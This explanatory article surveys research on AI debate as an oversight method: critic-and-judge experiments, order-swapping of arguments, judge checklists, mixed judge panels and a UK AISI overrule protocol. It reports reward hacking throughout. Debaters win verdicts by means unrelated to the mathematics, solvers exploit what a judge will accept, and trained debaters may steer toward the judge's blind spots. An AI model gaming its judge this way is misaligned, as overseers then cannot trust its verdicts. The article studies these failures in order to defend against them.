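In every version, the models learned to win some verdicts in ways unrelated to the mathematics. The researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words because the critic soon won almost every case in preliminary runs without a limit. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, team members explain that the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its critique to a solution it has already seen. But they worry that a word limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors. They don't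 require the critic to be honest, since developers would discard its critiques after training and keep only the solver.

In one of two further experiments on whether honest debaters can win, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's peak accuracy was close to that of a solver that hadn't been given it. The researchers suggest that the solver could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. This fits the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but accuracy recovered in the same way without a critic, so refutation can't be the whole explanation.

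In the other, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. A judge would look stubborn if it updated too little on critiques or if its prior favoured the solution too strongly. Telling these two causes apart would require the judge's probability before and after each critique, which the study did not collect.

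The study's main result concerns mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific false step. The researchers expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no clear right answer.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training, in five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the debate version, the same model then acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic.

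The researchers scored judges separately on how well they identified right and wrong answers, then averaged the two scores so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answer themselves instead of relying on what the debaters wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
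|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without debate. The critic in these pairs was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, while in the other two pairs it was about as good. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge which answers are right and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check rather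 than testimony to summarise.

Probability theory explains why checking matters when the critic is no better than the judge. Suppose both are right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. If the judge hears only whether the critic agrees, a disagreement leaves it at even odds, because the likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3 cancel. Even with perfect weighing of the testimony, its overall accuracy stays at 75%. To do better, the judge has to learn something from the critic's reasons. So the lack of gain in the last two pairs isn't by itself a sign of bias. But the experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it has only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two.

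In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. On the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that a weakened judge benefits from a reply, possibly because Elasky and colleagues' critics had not trained against the judge. A reply may help more once a critic has learned how to win unfairly.

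### Swapping the order of arguments

The simplest protection against order effects is to run the judge twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal cases after reading arguments from two advocates that were also language models, a setting much like a debate. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. A consistent preference for the first or last speaker could not fully explain these changes.

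Verdicts that change when the answers swap places are also much less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. When a verdict stayed the same after the swap, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. When it changed, the original verdict was right only 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The paper also used the judge's internal activations during the first run to predict which verdicts would change, which could let developers skip some second runs.

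Discarding the unstable verdicts improves accuracy only slightly. If swapping changes a judge's verdict on 20% of pairs, and the judge is right on 49% of those and 65% of the rest, discarding the 20% raises its accuracy from 62% to 65%. Most of the judge's errors stay the same after a swap, so swapping can't detect them. Better judges also need this check less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping changed 32% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B but only 12% to 15% of those from stronger MiniMax models.

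Debaters can also write their speeches at the same time, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. Neither side can then respond to the other within a round. This removes one advantage of going second, but the judge still reads one speech before the other.

### Telling judges what to check

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, as some legal scholars have proposed for courts. Before deciding, the judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the logic is valid and how each side answered the other's points. The researchers did not test the checklist, but their results hint that it might help. Among people who explained their decisions, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

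Much of that difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks pointed to the culprit. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, but only 4 of the other 16 were. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest (63% against 76%). Directing judges toward physical evidence would therefore help when the decisive clue is physical and might mislead them when it isn't.

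More instructions don't always make a better judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge a simpler prompt, it did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The DeepMind researchers tried two other ways to help their judge. In one, the solver set out its work in numbered steps, and in the other, the judge saw two solutions to compare. Both setups did worse than the ordinary version without a critic, and the judge that compared solutions was exploited sooner.

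The most promising instruction may be to verify the critic's claims, since the judges in the successful pairs did this. But Elasky and colleagues observed this behaviour without trying to produce it. A judge that fails to check a program may be unable to check it, in which case telling it to do so would make little difference.

### Mixed panels of judges

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated the correlation between the errors of judges running the same model at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on one test. When n votes have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random variation as much as averaging

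n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Seven copies of a Qwen3 judge are therefore worth about one independent judge, and seven copies of a MiniMax judge about 1.4.

Mixing models from different companies should make their errors less correlated, and Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped varied panels of seven but not uniform ones. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, mixed panels also did worse than they would have with independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of several models never clearly beat the most accurate of them.

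The same paper found that when Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, was confident and wrong, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. Some of these cases may reflect errors in the answer key, which would make any good judge look wrong. If most are real mistakes by the models, a debater that learned to exploit such a mistake in one judge could probably win over the whole panel.

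### Letting one debater overrule the judge

All these protections are meant to find or average out the judge's errors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has instead proposed a way to make debate safe even if some errors remain in unknown places. Such errors are a weak point in the safety argument sketched by Buhl and colleagues, which depends on the claim that a system that does well in debate is mostly honest.

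The proposal treats debate as a way to reduce a hard question to many smaller ones that a person can answer. It assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of these questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show it is false. Bob may overrule the person's answers on up to a fraction ε of all the questions.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. If her case depends on a chain of ten answers, Bob can break it by overruling one, so she needs other support for the same conclusion. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help, because Bob can overrule a whole category if it is rare enough.

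Bob can't list in advance every question he would overrule, so the protocol uses a saved copy of him, called Cliff:

1. The debaters receive a question.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob in his current state. This copy is Cliff.
3. For any smaller question, the system can ask Cliff whether to reject the person's answer. It resets Cliff each time, so that earlier questions can't influence the decision.
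4. The system tries Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he rejects no more than ε of them.
5. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob supplies the answer.

Cliff must decide what to reject before the debate has shown which questions matter, and the proposal acknowledges that this could be very hard. Nobody has yet reported an experiment with the protocol.

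A more basic difficulty is deciding whether "all questions" means the questions people ordinarily face or the ones that come up once debaters have trained. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. Trained debaters might steer toward unusual questions that mostly fall within that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong in most debates. UK AISI's post raises this objection itself and concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

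In DeepMind's experiments, a judge without a critic became less reliable as the solver learned what it would accept, even though the judge itself did not change. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that training AI systems to do safety research can be expected to concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Developers could measure ε on the questions that trained debaters produce, but they would need to know how often the judge is wrong on those questions, many of which have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of these questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the strictest rule that still allows useful work, which may not be strict enough to be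 safe.

Another reader asked whether Alice could ever win on a specialised subject. If questions about contract law make up 0.5% of all questions and ε is 1%, Bob could overrule every answer about contract law. Measuring ε within each subject would prevent this, but would require estimating the judge's error rate separately for each one.

The protocol is also less suited to base-rate neglect than to some other errors, because it assumes that the judge is right on most questions. A judge that neglects base rates could be wrong on a large share of the questions where the prior strongly favors one answer. The proposal leaves errors to other methods when it is known where they occur.
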